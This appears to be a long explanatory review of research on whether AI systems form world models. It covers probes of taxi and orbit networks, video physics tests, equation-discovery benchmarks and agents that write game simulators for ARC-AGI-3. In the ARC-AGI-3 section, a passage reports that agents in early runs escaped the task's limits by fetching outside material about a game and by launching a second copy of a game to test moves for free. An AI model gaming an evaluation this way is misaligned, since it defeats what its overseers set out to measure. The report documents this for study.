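Beckmann and colleagues also dispute what the compression measure shows. They inspected 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the network's activations placed the taxi at the correct intersection after both histories. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the histories fixed lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, so the score seems to depend heavily on how hard the rest of the trip is. Strengthening the signal for the correct position throughout each trip raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on a hard detour test from 63 to 72 percent.

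This is a persuasive defense of one network, but it doesn't apply to the other two. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 and 17.1 percent of intersections in the networks trained on shortest routes, with and without variation. Those networks also failed almost every trip in the detour test. The original conclusion, that a network can give excellent directions without a usable map, still holds for them. Even a network with a good map is unreliable if it often loses track of where it is.

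Other researchers have improved the results by changing the training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. This raised compression to 0.71 and gave the best results of the methods compared on both compression and detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* reports that training a network to predict several turns ahead improved compression and made its routes more robust, though it tested detours on only 1 percent of turns. All these follow-ups used small networks trained on taxi routes alone. No one seems to have published a repeat of the taxi test on a general-purpose model from 2026.

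### From planetary orbits to the law of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which made it possible to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to problems Kepler's description can't handle. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits as Kepler did would also learn Newton's law.

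They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position. It did so almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. They then gave it a new task, predicting the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples to learn the task.

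The researchers first used our own solar system. They supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, trained the network further on those examples and asked for the forces at the other points. The predictions were poor. They then trained it on force magnitudes from thousands of other solar systems and summarized its predictions with *symbolic regression*, a program that searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, including

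$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),\qquad F\propto\sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\tfrac{1}{m_1}\right),\qquad F\propto\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$$

As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression found Newton's law in all five samples.

These formulas are better read as signs that the network's predictions followed no simple law than as the network's own theory of gravity. Three of the five leave out distance. The first formula above gives nearly the same force for every planet, because no planet in the simulations had more than a thousandth of the sun's mass. Vafa and colleagues similarly conclude that the network relied on rules of thumb specific to each task.

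They also ran a more general test, called an *inductive bias probe*, which examines a network's predictions, whereas the probes in earlier experiments read activations. The researchers trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each with a different made-up quantity that depended only on the true state of the orbit. If the network had organized its knowledge around that state, the copies should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. But they often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

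In this test on Othello, networks tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When asked to reproduce the whole board, they often got discs wrong, but the boards they produced still allowed the right set of legal moves. The taxi network also tends to group intersections by their legal turns, and Beckmann and colleagues showed that this can coexist with an accurate map. Such grouping is a natural shortcut for a network trained only to predict the next move.

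An additional experiment tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law of gravitation surely appeared many times in the models' training data. The experiment was too small to show much about language models in general, and it didn't include the full inductive bias probe.

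### Getting Newton's law from a different design

Two studies from February 2026 reached more favorable results. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the network's design. For the original network, Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word in a vocabulary rather than a number, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only partly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from its representations of the bins, $R^2$ was about 0.86. A network that can't locate a planet precisely can't work out its distance from the sun, and the force depends on that distance.

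Liu and colleagues switched to ordinary numbers and added a little noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors would not compound. The network then made good long-range predictions but still had not learned Newton's law. Whether it learned the law depended on how many past positions it could use.

| Past positions available | Best $R^2$ for force | Best $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
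|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, the network fits an ellipse and continues it, much as Kepler would. With two positions, it computes the force. The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

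where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration, or the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To predict the curve, the network has to add the last term, so it can hardly succeed without computing something equivalent to the force.

The result depended partly on what the researchers already knew. They chose a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two, and they knew to look for a force in the activations. They acknowledge that their network never outputs the law. Their task was simpler than the original, with one planet, a fixed sun and a single time interval, and they checked the outcome with linear probes instead of a new task. The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately than the one limited to two positions. An ellipse is a correct rule for a single planet, so learning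 the force law would do little to improve a network's predictions of such orbits.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the test rather than the design. They repeated the orbit experiment and argue that the additional training on forces erased what the network had learned. To avoid this, they left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its activations. They measured how well different methods predicted the force in 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits.

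| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Retraining only the network's last layer | 0.65 |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 |

Retraining weakened the network's information about the planet's speed and distance but not about mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the training examples all having a star of the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our solar system better than the larger test by Vafa and colleagues, in which the stars ranged from half to five times the sun's mass and the network still failed.

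The unchanged network doesn't contain a clean version of Newton's law either. The probe's predictions were off by about 25 percent on average, and the formula that best described them had a $1/r^2$ term plus an extra term that isn't in Newton's law. For a simulated supernova, the network had failed to learn the dynamics and the probe found almost nothing, but full retraining produced a correlation of 0.71. Retraining can therefore make a network seem to know either less or more than it does.

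The two sets of results are compatible, because a network can contain information about force without using it when learning a related task. The probe is better for studying what the network has absorbed, but the original result is more of a concern for anyone who plans to adapt the network to a new job, as companies routinely do with large models. All of these experiments used networks trained only on simulated physics, and no one appears to have repeated them at large scale on a general-purpose model of 2026.

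### Physical law in generated video

For video generation, researchers have tested recent commercial systems. Developers often promote these systems as world models, arguing that a system can't produce a convincing video of a falling glass without some model of how glasses fall.

Du, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, had five leading systems generate videos based on real recordings of clear physical processes, and asked experts to mark every physical error. The experts found at least one error in 83.3 percent of videos with an outside viewpoint and 93.5 percent of those with a first-person viewpoint. *PhyGround* (2026) gives examples of physical errors, such as unsupported objects that hover, stationary objects that start moving by themselves, solid objects that pass through each other and glass that fails to shatter. One of its examples of a gravity error comes from Google's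 Veo 3.1.

Those percentages are based on a strict standard. If a glass falls and breaks correctly but one fragment vanishes, the video counts as flawed. The recordings also show scenes in which physics matters. A system could have learned a lot of physics and still make one visible mistake in most clips.

*Principia* (2026) comes closer to testing rules, because it checks whether quantities within a video have the relation that a physical law requires. For example, two balls dropped together from the same height should land together, whatever the lighting or camera angle. It found that the generators produce attractive images but don't keep to such relations. *Principia* also tested models that answer questions about videos. Most did little better than chance at telling physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones, and the best was right 67 percent of the time.

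Video models have improved quickly, so the low scores of the first systems don't show how well current ones perform. Physics-IQ, a widely used test of physical understanding in video, originally covered systems such as the first Sora, Runway and Stable Video Diffusion. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes newer systems as markedly better and uses the Physics-IQ scenes to evaluate Sora 2, Veo 3, Wan 2.1 and Cosmos-Predict2.5, the last of which its developers built specifically to simulate the physical world. But the failures in *Physion-Eval* and *Principia* are from 2026, so they are harder to dismiss as the faults of old models.

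A video generator's physics errors are only weak evidence about other AI systems. The generator is trained to produce images that resemble real footage, and a viewer may not notice if a ball lands slightly late. A language model might state the correct physical law but be unable to depict its effects frame by frame.

### Exploring an unfamiliar environment

The taxi and orbit networks learned from fixed records and could not experiment. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduces WorldTest, a procedure in which a system can. The system first explores an environment freely, then answers questions that depend on how the environment works. It gets no score while exploring, so it has to decide for itself what is worth finding out.

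AutumnBench applies this procedure to small grid worlds, each defined by a short program, and compares AI models with people recruited online. It also includes a reference player with access to the true programs, which shows how well a player can do on each kind of question when given a perfect model of the grid world. The people outperformed the AI models, which were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3.

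The comparison is a fair test of whether a system can gather the evidence it needs, which the theorems and probes don't cover. But all five models date from 2025, and the result may no longer hold. On ARC-AGI-3, a separate set of unfamiliar games that people can solve, the best score in the ARC Prize Foundation's like-for-like tests rose from under 1 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September.

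### Asking a system to state the law

A more direct test is to ask for the law itself. This makes the answer easy to inspect, and it guards against a problem that good predictions can conceal. Suppose a force really falls with the square of the distance, and a system measures it only at distances between 1 and 2. The formula

$$F=0.722\,r^2-2.917\,r+3.194$$

stays within 10 percent of the true value, $1/r^2$, over that whole range. At a distance of 4, it gives a force of about 3.1 when the true value is 0.0625. A test on new measurements between 1 and 2 would give this formula a good score, but a physicist would reject it on sight, because it has the force growing with distance beyond about 2.

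Well-known laws make poor test questions because a language model can recite them. NewtonBench, described in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), therefore alters them. Each of its 324 tasks, which cover 12 areas of physics, uses a changed version of a familiar law. An altered law of gravity might, for example, make the force fall with distance to the power 1.5. The AI chooses experiments, sees the results and has to name the hidden equation, which is sometimes one of several equations in a larger system. LLM-SRBench, another test of equation discovery, also uses problems designed to make memorized answers less useful.

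NewtonBench has become a standard test for 2026 systems. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) runs it on Gemini models and Meta's Muse Glimmer, and measures whether the submitted formula matches the hidden one and how well it predicts 5,000 new cases. A language model, Gemini 4 Argon, checks whether the two formulas have the same form, ignoring the values of their constants.

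NewtonBench leaves out much of what Newton did. As *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, the test tells the system which variables matter. A system given two masses and a distance has to find how they combine, but it doesn't have to come up with the idea of mass, because people have already supplied it. In the runs with Gemini and Muse Glimmer, the measurements also contained no error, unlike real measurements.

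Newer benchmarks use problems from published research. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) takes data and equations from the scientific literature, and adds "parallel" versions in which the true equation is a new variant of the published one. It scores each proposed law on scientific validity as well as fit, and finds that models struggle to achieve both. Models also don't consistently pick the best law from the candidates they have produced, so part of the difficulty is judging laws rather than proposing them.

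*EurekaBench* (2026) also tests whether people learn anything from a discovered mechanism. In fusion research, for example, different models of turbulence predict different power outputs for the same reactor. A scientist who works out why also learns what might happen in a larger reactor or a stronger magnetic field. *EurekaBench* compared seven AI agents with human scientists on how well their mechanisms predicted data and how much insight those mechanisms offered. The strongest agents roughly matched the scientists on prediction but fell well short on insight. The paper attributes this shortfall to the agents' narrow focus on improving predictive accuracy.

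This resembles the orbit result, but it involves current systems and takes a form that people can check. Rewarding an agent for fit doesn't push it toward laws that explain more, just as training a network only to predict orbits doesn't push it beyond ellipses. But insight is harder to score than prediction, and a low score may partly reflect what the judges expected an insight to look like.

### How far the failures apply to current systems

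The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell are prominent skeptics of the claim that language models have robust models of the world. On a skeptical reading, the taxi, orbit and video results have the same explanation. Training a system to make predictions rewards any method that works on the training data, and a large collection of shortcuts usually works. The system then looks competent until a detour or a new task takes it outside that data, and its earlier performance gives no warning that it will fail.

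The usual objection to this evidence is that the tests used small or outdated models. That is a strong reason not to draw conclusions about today's language models from the taxi and orbit networks, which were trained only on turns or coordinates. The objection also applies to AutumnBench and the seating puzzles. It doesn't apply to generated video or the discovery of scientific laws, where recent systems still show failures in tests from 2026.

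The reply also assumes that larger networks would do better, but the follow-up studies give this only limited support. Beckmann and colleagues trained a much narrower network on the same kind of random walks, and it succeeded on 77.5 percent of trips in the hard detour test, compared with 63.1 percent for the large one. Liu and colleagues trained small networks on a simpler task, predicting the position of a point swinging back and forth along a line. Giving these networks more room to represent positions soon stopped improving how well they represented space, whereas using fewer, coarser bins helped a lot. In both studies, the form and variety of the data mattered more than the size of the network. General-purpose models differ from these networks in both data and size, so neither the failures nor the remedies necessarily apply to them.

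A failed test doesn't show what caused the failure, which is a more serious problem for the skeptics. The best taxi network had a map but lost track of its position on it. The orbit network contained approximate information about force but didn't use it after retraining. Both faults are real, but they need different fixes, and neither shows that learning from data can't produce the right rules.

Most of the tests also require a network to apply a law unaided, one prediction after another, whereas a scientist using Newton's law writes down the equation and lets a computer calculate the orbit. A language model that can write and run programs could do the same. Its predictions would then depend on whether the program is right, rather than on how reliably its network can do the calculation itself.

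## Experiments in which AI agents write their own models as programs

Since 2024, researchers have built AI agents that write down the rules of their environment as a program, first for simple grid worlds, then for board and card games, and in 2026 for puzzle games that come without instructions. These programs are formal models written by AI, so the experiments are a more direct test than probes or orbit predictions of whether AI systems can take over writing such models from people.

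### How the loop works

Most of these agents go through the same cycle.

1. The agent acts and records each action and its result.
2. It writes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
3. It runs the recorded actions through the program and compares the predictions with what actually happened. This is replay verification.
4. Where they differ, it repairs the program and replays the record again.
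5. A planner searches inside the program for actions that reach the goal.
6. The agent carries out the plan and adds the results to the record. If something unexpected happens, it goes back to step 4.

Suppose a game contains a closed door, a switch and a lamp that is off. The agent's first program has a single rule, that a push opens the door. The agent pushes, and the door stays closed. It presses the switch, and the lamp lights up. It pushes again, and this time the door opens. The first program fails the replay at the first push, so the agent rewrites it:

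```
def step(door, lamp, action):
    if action == "press switch":
        lamp = not lamp
    if action == "push" and lamp:
        door = "open"
    return door, lamp
```

This version reproduces all three results. If the next level starts with another closed door and an unlit lamp, the planner can find the two-move solution without using any moves on trial and error. Passing the replay doesn't prove that the program is right, since a program in which every second push opens the door also fits the same record.

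### Simulating the world or writing a simulator

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) presented an early agent that writes its model of the world as a Python program. The agent builds the program from its interactions with an environment and revises it when new results contradict it.

To encourage exploration, WorldCoder also requires that the program be optimistic as well as fit the record. A program is optimistic if the planner can find some way to earn a reward inside it. In the door example, after the first push fails, a program in which nothing ever opens the door would fit the record but leave the planner with nothing to try. The optimism rule excludes that program, so the agent has to propose something that might work, such as the switch, and can then test it.

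Tang and colleagues tested the agent on grid worlds and household-style planning tasks. It needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning agents and less computation than agents that call a language model before every move. It could also transfer what it had learned.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that WorldCoder's language model builds a simulation that runs without it, whereas many other agents use a language model to simulate the world. This saves computing because planning only requires running Python once the program exists. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction and describes a language model that builds such a simulation as the world model's author.

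A program also avoids accumulating small errors. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, language models trained to predict the next state get about 99 percent of single steps right in some structured text environments. If the errors are independent, such a model will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). A correct program gets every step right however long the plan is, but a program with a faulty rule repeats the error every time that rule applies.

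Getting the program right can take many attempts. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) searches for a correct program with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero also uses to choose moves. The search determines whether to extend a draft program, improve one that runs or fix one that crashes.

### Turning written rules into code

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to two-player games, some with dice or hidden cards. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in ordinary language and records of five matches played with random moves. From these, Gemini had to write a complete Python simulator, with functions for legal moves, the effect of each move, what each player can see, the score and the end of the game.

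For every recorded move in the five sample games, software tested whether the program produced the right next state, reward and list of legal moves. When a test failed, the language model received the error message and tried again. The method kept several versions of the program and usually chose to repair one that passed many tests or had been repaired only a few times. It stopped when a version passed every test or after 500 calls to the language model.

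An exact check of this kind would not work for random events. If a program draws its own random number to decide whether the sticking door opens, its result will often differ from the record even if its probability of 0.8 is correct. Lehrach and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each dice roll or card deal as a move by an extra player called "chance". The record includes those moves, so the rest of the program can be deterministic.

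To play, the agent ran Monte Carlo tree search on its program, with 1,000 simulations before each move. Its opponents included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly, and the same tree search run on the game's true code. The table gives the results for the five games without hidden information, averaged over the agent going first and going second.

| Game | Moves the program predicted correctly | Win / draw / loss against Gemini | Share of wins by forfeit | Win / draw / loss against the true code |
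|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 2.5 / 97.5 / 0% | 0% | 0 / 100 / 0% |
| Connect Four | 100% | 100 / 0 / 0% | 1.5% | 48.5 / 0 / 51.5% |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 100 / 0 / 0% | 100% | 7.5 / 0 / 92.5% |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 100% | 91 / 0.5 / 8.5% | 0% | 62.5 / 0 / 37.5% |
| Generalized chess | 100% | 100 / 0 / 0% | 94.5% | 33.5 / 36.5 / 30% |

Lehrach and colleagues invented the two generalized games, so Gemini can't have copied their code from the internet. Writing the program took an average of two calls to the language model for Connect Four and about five for generalized chess.

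The perfect scores against Gemini need careful interpretation because the playing software didn't show players which moves were legal, and a player who tried an illegal move forfeited the game. All of the agent's wins in backgammon and nearly all in generalized chess came from Gemini's forfeits. These wins show the benefit of a program that can list the legal moves, but not that the agent is a strong player. Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are better evidence that searching inside the program leads to good moves, because Gemini rarely or never forfeited those games.

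Lehrach and colleagues write that neither the agent nor the player with the true code clearly won any of these games. Their detailed results broadly support this except in backgammon, where the agent lost more than nine games in ten. It lost even though its program predicts 99.9 percent of test moves correctly, so high accuracy may not be enough to ensure good play.

For games with hidden information, the language model also writes a function that takes what a player has seen and returns a possible history of the game. A poker player, for example, has to consider which cards the opponent might hold, so the history includes the deal. A test runs this guessed history through the simulator and checks that it leads to the same observations. The guesses became less accurate in a harder version of the experiment, where the sample games showed only what one player could see instead of all the cards.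 Accuracy on test positions in a bargaining game fell from 100 to 67 percent, but the agent's play against Gemini worsened much less.

The agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games. It lost more often than it won in Hand of War, one of the invented games, when the sample games revealed all the cards. Its worst program was for gin rummy, which has a complicated, multi-stage scoring phase. After 500 calls, that program still got more than a fifth of test moves wrong. The agent officially beat Gemini at gin rummy because Gemini forfeited at least 99 percent of the time, but it lost slightly on average against a player that moved at random.

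People had already written down the rules of all these games, so the language model only had to translate them into code, not discover them. If a rule never came up in the five sample games, no test covered it, and the program depended entirely on the written text for that rule. People also supplied the ontology, since the rules were already written in terms of cards, pieces and turns.

In *Agent2World* (2025), Hu, Xia and colleagues describe a system that translates less complete descriptions into programs. One AI agent searches the web for missing details, another writes the program, and two more test it, one of them by taking actions in it. Given 103 descriptions of planning problems, the small language model GPT-4.1-mini wrote programs that ran in 45.5 percent of cases when it had one attempt, and in 93.1 percent when it worked within this system. The text of the one-attempt programs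 was similar to that of the correct ones, although more than half of them didn't run.

An agent can fill gaps in its model from the web only if someone has described the environment. In a new environment, it has to infer the rules from what happens, as the agent with the switch and the lamp did.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation announced ARC-AGI-3, the main test of this ability, in March 2026. It consists of 135 hand-designed, turn-based games. Each game has several levels, and later levels usually add new rules. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells and a few unexplained actions with names such as "ACTION3", and has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

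The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it takes relative to a human baseline. Actions taken to explore count, but thinking and running simulations do not. Published scores for individual games imply that later levels count for more. In a six-level game, a player that completes the first four levels efficiently and then gets stuck scores (1+2+3+4)/(1+2+3+4+5+6), or 47.6 percent.

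In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and the models' written reasoning. Coding agents compared the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out the rule that made it useful. In one game, Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth action that one control turned a container and another poured paint, but it never concluded that it should turn the container before pouring.

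Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they completed a level with a wrong theory. Opus 4.7, for example, finished the first level of one game in 37 actions using the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

A written, testable program might prevent failures like these, because replaying the record would expose a theory that doesn't fit. However, the official test gave the models no way to run code and made it hard for them to remember their own reasoning. GPT-5.5 also didn't return its reasoning there, so ARC Prize had to analyze reasoning from a separate run with a different setup.

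In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (May 2026), Rodionov gave the models the tools to write such a program. The agent uses Codex, OpenAI's software that lets a language model edit files and run programs. It starts each game with empty templates for three parts of a model: the rules for how the game changes, the conversion between the screen and the program's internal state, and a planner. Other programs replay past attempts and check whether the planner can solve completed levels inside the model. When the agent carries out a plan, another program compares each new screen with the predicted one and stops at the first mismatch. Between stages of play, the agent receives prompts to simplify its code.

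On ARC Prize's 25 public games, the agent solved 15 with GPT-5.5 and 8 with the older GPT-5.4. The average scores were 58.1 and 41.3 percent. Technical failures or usage limits cut short seven of GPT-5.5's ten unsolved games. Rodionov didn't restart them, because difficult games take longer and so are interrupted more often, and replacing only those runs would have inflated the score.

Results on individual games varied a lot. GPT-5.4 scored 100 percent on a game where the stronger GPT-5.5 scored 57.8 percent. Rodionov suggests that an agent may commit too early to a wrong program and then keep refining it instead of considering alternatives.

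Earlier versions of the setup also let agents get around the task. One agent appears to have found a game's real name and downloaded outside material about it. Another appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without penalty. Such a copy is a perfect model of the game, so an agent that has one doesn't need to write a model itself. Rodionov closed these loopholes and discarded the affected results.

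Other groups have built similar agents for the same games. *OPINE-World* (2026) separates playing from program writing and replays recorded changes in objects instead of whole screens. *Tycho* (2026) also uses programs as world models. These agents differ in so many ways that comparing their scores wouldn't show how much the programs help.

### How much a maintained program helps

Rodionov's first agent combined a program, replay checks and simplification, so no one could tell from its score which of them mattered. In July, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four variants of a simpler agent, all of which could write files and run Python.

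- The *text* variant had to keep a description of the game in words. It could write throwaway scripts but didn't have to maintain a program.
- The *program* variant also had to maintain a simulator of the game and planning code, in any form it liked.
- The *simplification* variant had the same task, plus regular prompts to remove unnecessary distinctions and replace special cases with shared rules.
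- The *replay* variant added checking programs and a fixed layout for the code. Its model had to reproduce all 4,096 cells of the settled screen after every recorded action, except when a level ended.

Each variant played each of the 25 public games once with each model and setting. "High", "extra high" and "max" refer to how much reasoning the model does. Rodionov later ran the text and replay variants with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, after some software changes that applied to both. The table gives the average score in percent, with the number of unsolved levels out of 183 in parentheses.

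| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (85) | 33.5 (92) | 30.6 (88) | 39.2 (78) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (71) | 44.7 (73) | 53.1 (59) | 53.7 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (36) | 51.2 (53) | 58.4 (34) | 65.6 (22) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (17) | 69.7 (17) | 73.1 (14) | 74.8 (12) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 (5) | – | – | 99.0 (0) |
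| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0 (0) | – | – | 98.8 (0) |

Requiring agents to write their models as programs didn't help by itself. The program variant beat the text variant in only one of four comparisons, and with GPT-5.5 it did worse at both effort levels. Rodionov attributes this to agents spending effort on maintaining a simulator instead of solving the game. Simplification raised the score in three of four cases. The exception was GPT-5.4 at high effort, the weakest setting, where repeated rewriting may have damaged models that were only partly correct.

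The replay variant came first every time, with a lead of 2.3 to 13.1 points over the text variant. This lead may not come from the replay checks alone, because the replay variant also had ready-made templates and a fixed structure. Rodionov didn't test replay checks without simplification, or simplification of a purely textual model.

With one run per game, the size of these leads is very uncertain. For GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the replay variant scored higher than the text variant on ten games, lower on ten and the same on five. On one game, the replay variant left five of six levels unsolved, although it had done far better there at lower effort and with the older model. Based on the scores for each game, the average lead of 2.3 points has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The replay variant's first place in all six comparisons is better evidence, because the chance of that would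 be about 1 in 1,000 if the variants were equally good.

The extra points were expensive. Rodionov measured cost in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, weighted by their relative prices.

| Model and effort | Text, millions of tokens | Replay, millions of tokens | Ratio | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 81 | 148 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 98 | 204 | 2.1 | 13.1 |
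| GPT-5.5, high | 63 | 205 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 68 | 222 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 32 | 91 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 31 | 103 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

GPT-5.5 improved more with extra reasoning than with the replay variant, and used far fewer additional tokens. Raising the text variant from high to extra-high effort added 13.7 points and used about 8 percent more tokens, while switching to the replay variant at high effort added 6.8 points and used more than three times as many tokens.

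With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text variant completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. The replay variant needed 7,758. Its score still fell slightly short of 100, because actions saved on one level don't offset extra actions on another. Rodionov concludes that none of the three requirements was necessary for this model to solve these games efficiently.

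The agent in the text variant could still use formal models. It could write a small simulator whenever it needed one, plan a few moves with it and then stop using it. The comparison tests the effect of requiring the agent to maintain a program throughout the game. For these games, a developer who cares only about performance has less reason to require such a program from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort, which gained 13 points from the full treatment.

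The evidence has other limits. A single author wrote both papers, and the July comparison is a preprint that nobody else seems to have repeated. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 call the public games an easier demonstration set and warn against drawing general conclusions from them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after the games became public, so the models may have seen material about them in training. Rodionov hid the names of the test and the games, but a model could still recognize a game from its screen. The games are also deterministic and fairly small. In a noisier environment, exact replay might be impossible, and a maintained program could be more or less useful than it was here.

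### Scores under different test setups

ARC Prize's official test measures something different from Rodionov's experiments. Its standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, provides no tools, so the model can't run a program. ARC Prize keeps the harness simple so that comparisons between models are fair and the models' weaknesses are easier to see. The official scores come from a "semi-private" set of games, separate from the public ones.

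OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the standard harness also handicaps models by discarding their private reasoning after every action. The model then has to work out the game afresh each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once this record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

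The table sets official scores up to July 2026 beside GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public games under four setups.

| Model | Games | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | semi-private | standard harness | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | semi-private | standard harness | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | standard harness | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | semi-private | standard harness | 30.2% |
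| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | standard harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | reasoning kept, old material summarized | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | Codex, text variant, max effort | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | Codex, replay variant, max effort | 98.8% |

On the same public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 13 and 99 percent depending on the setup. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away a low score, but Rodionov's results also suggest that the standard harness keeps the model from showing much of what it can do. This weakens ARC Prize's trace analysis as evidence that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 couldn't form a working model of a game. When they seemed unable to build on an observation, they may sometimes have forgotten the reasoning behind it.

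The setup also accounts for much of the apparent benefit of writing programs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent in the official test and 58.1 percent with Rodionov's first agent, but executable models alone can't explain the difference, because the games were different and Codex also gave the model a lasting memory and the ability to run code. In July, at the same effort level, the text variant scored 58.9 percent without having to maintain a program.

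Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on the standard harness, which shows that a model can infer the rules of some unfamiliar games without running code. It may still use formal descriptions in its reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, which reports the score, says the model translated tasks into algebraic notation during the tests and came up with equations for reflections by itself. Those equations are very small formal models written by an AI. Without tools, though, the model had to calculate their consequences in its own reasoning, where no replay program could catch a mistake.

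## How an AI-written model can pass its checks and still be wrong

Replay verification can expose a mistake in a program only if the recorded play includes a situation where the mistake matters. Developers often fill the record with random play, which is easy to generate. A planner then uses the program to play well, and good play leads to situations that random players seldom reach. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measures how much harm this mismatch can do.

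### A rule that matters only at move 100

Lehrach and colleagues used essentially this check for board and card games, where a program passes if it correctly predicts every move in a sample of random games. Aguilar Martín found that, on small games with complete rules, programs that passed were also right, or very nearly so, in the positions a planner visits. For tic-tac-toe, comparing all 5,478 reachable positions with the true game revealed no error that could affect play.

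The check can fail when a rule matters in skilled play but rarely comes up in random play. Such rules were hard to find. In Connect Four, every added rule that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12 percent of random games, so a sample of 40 such games would almost certainly reveal it.

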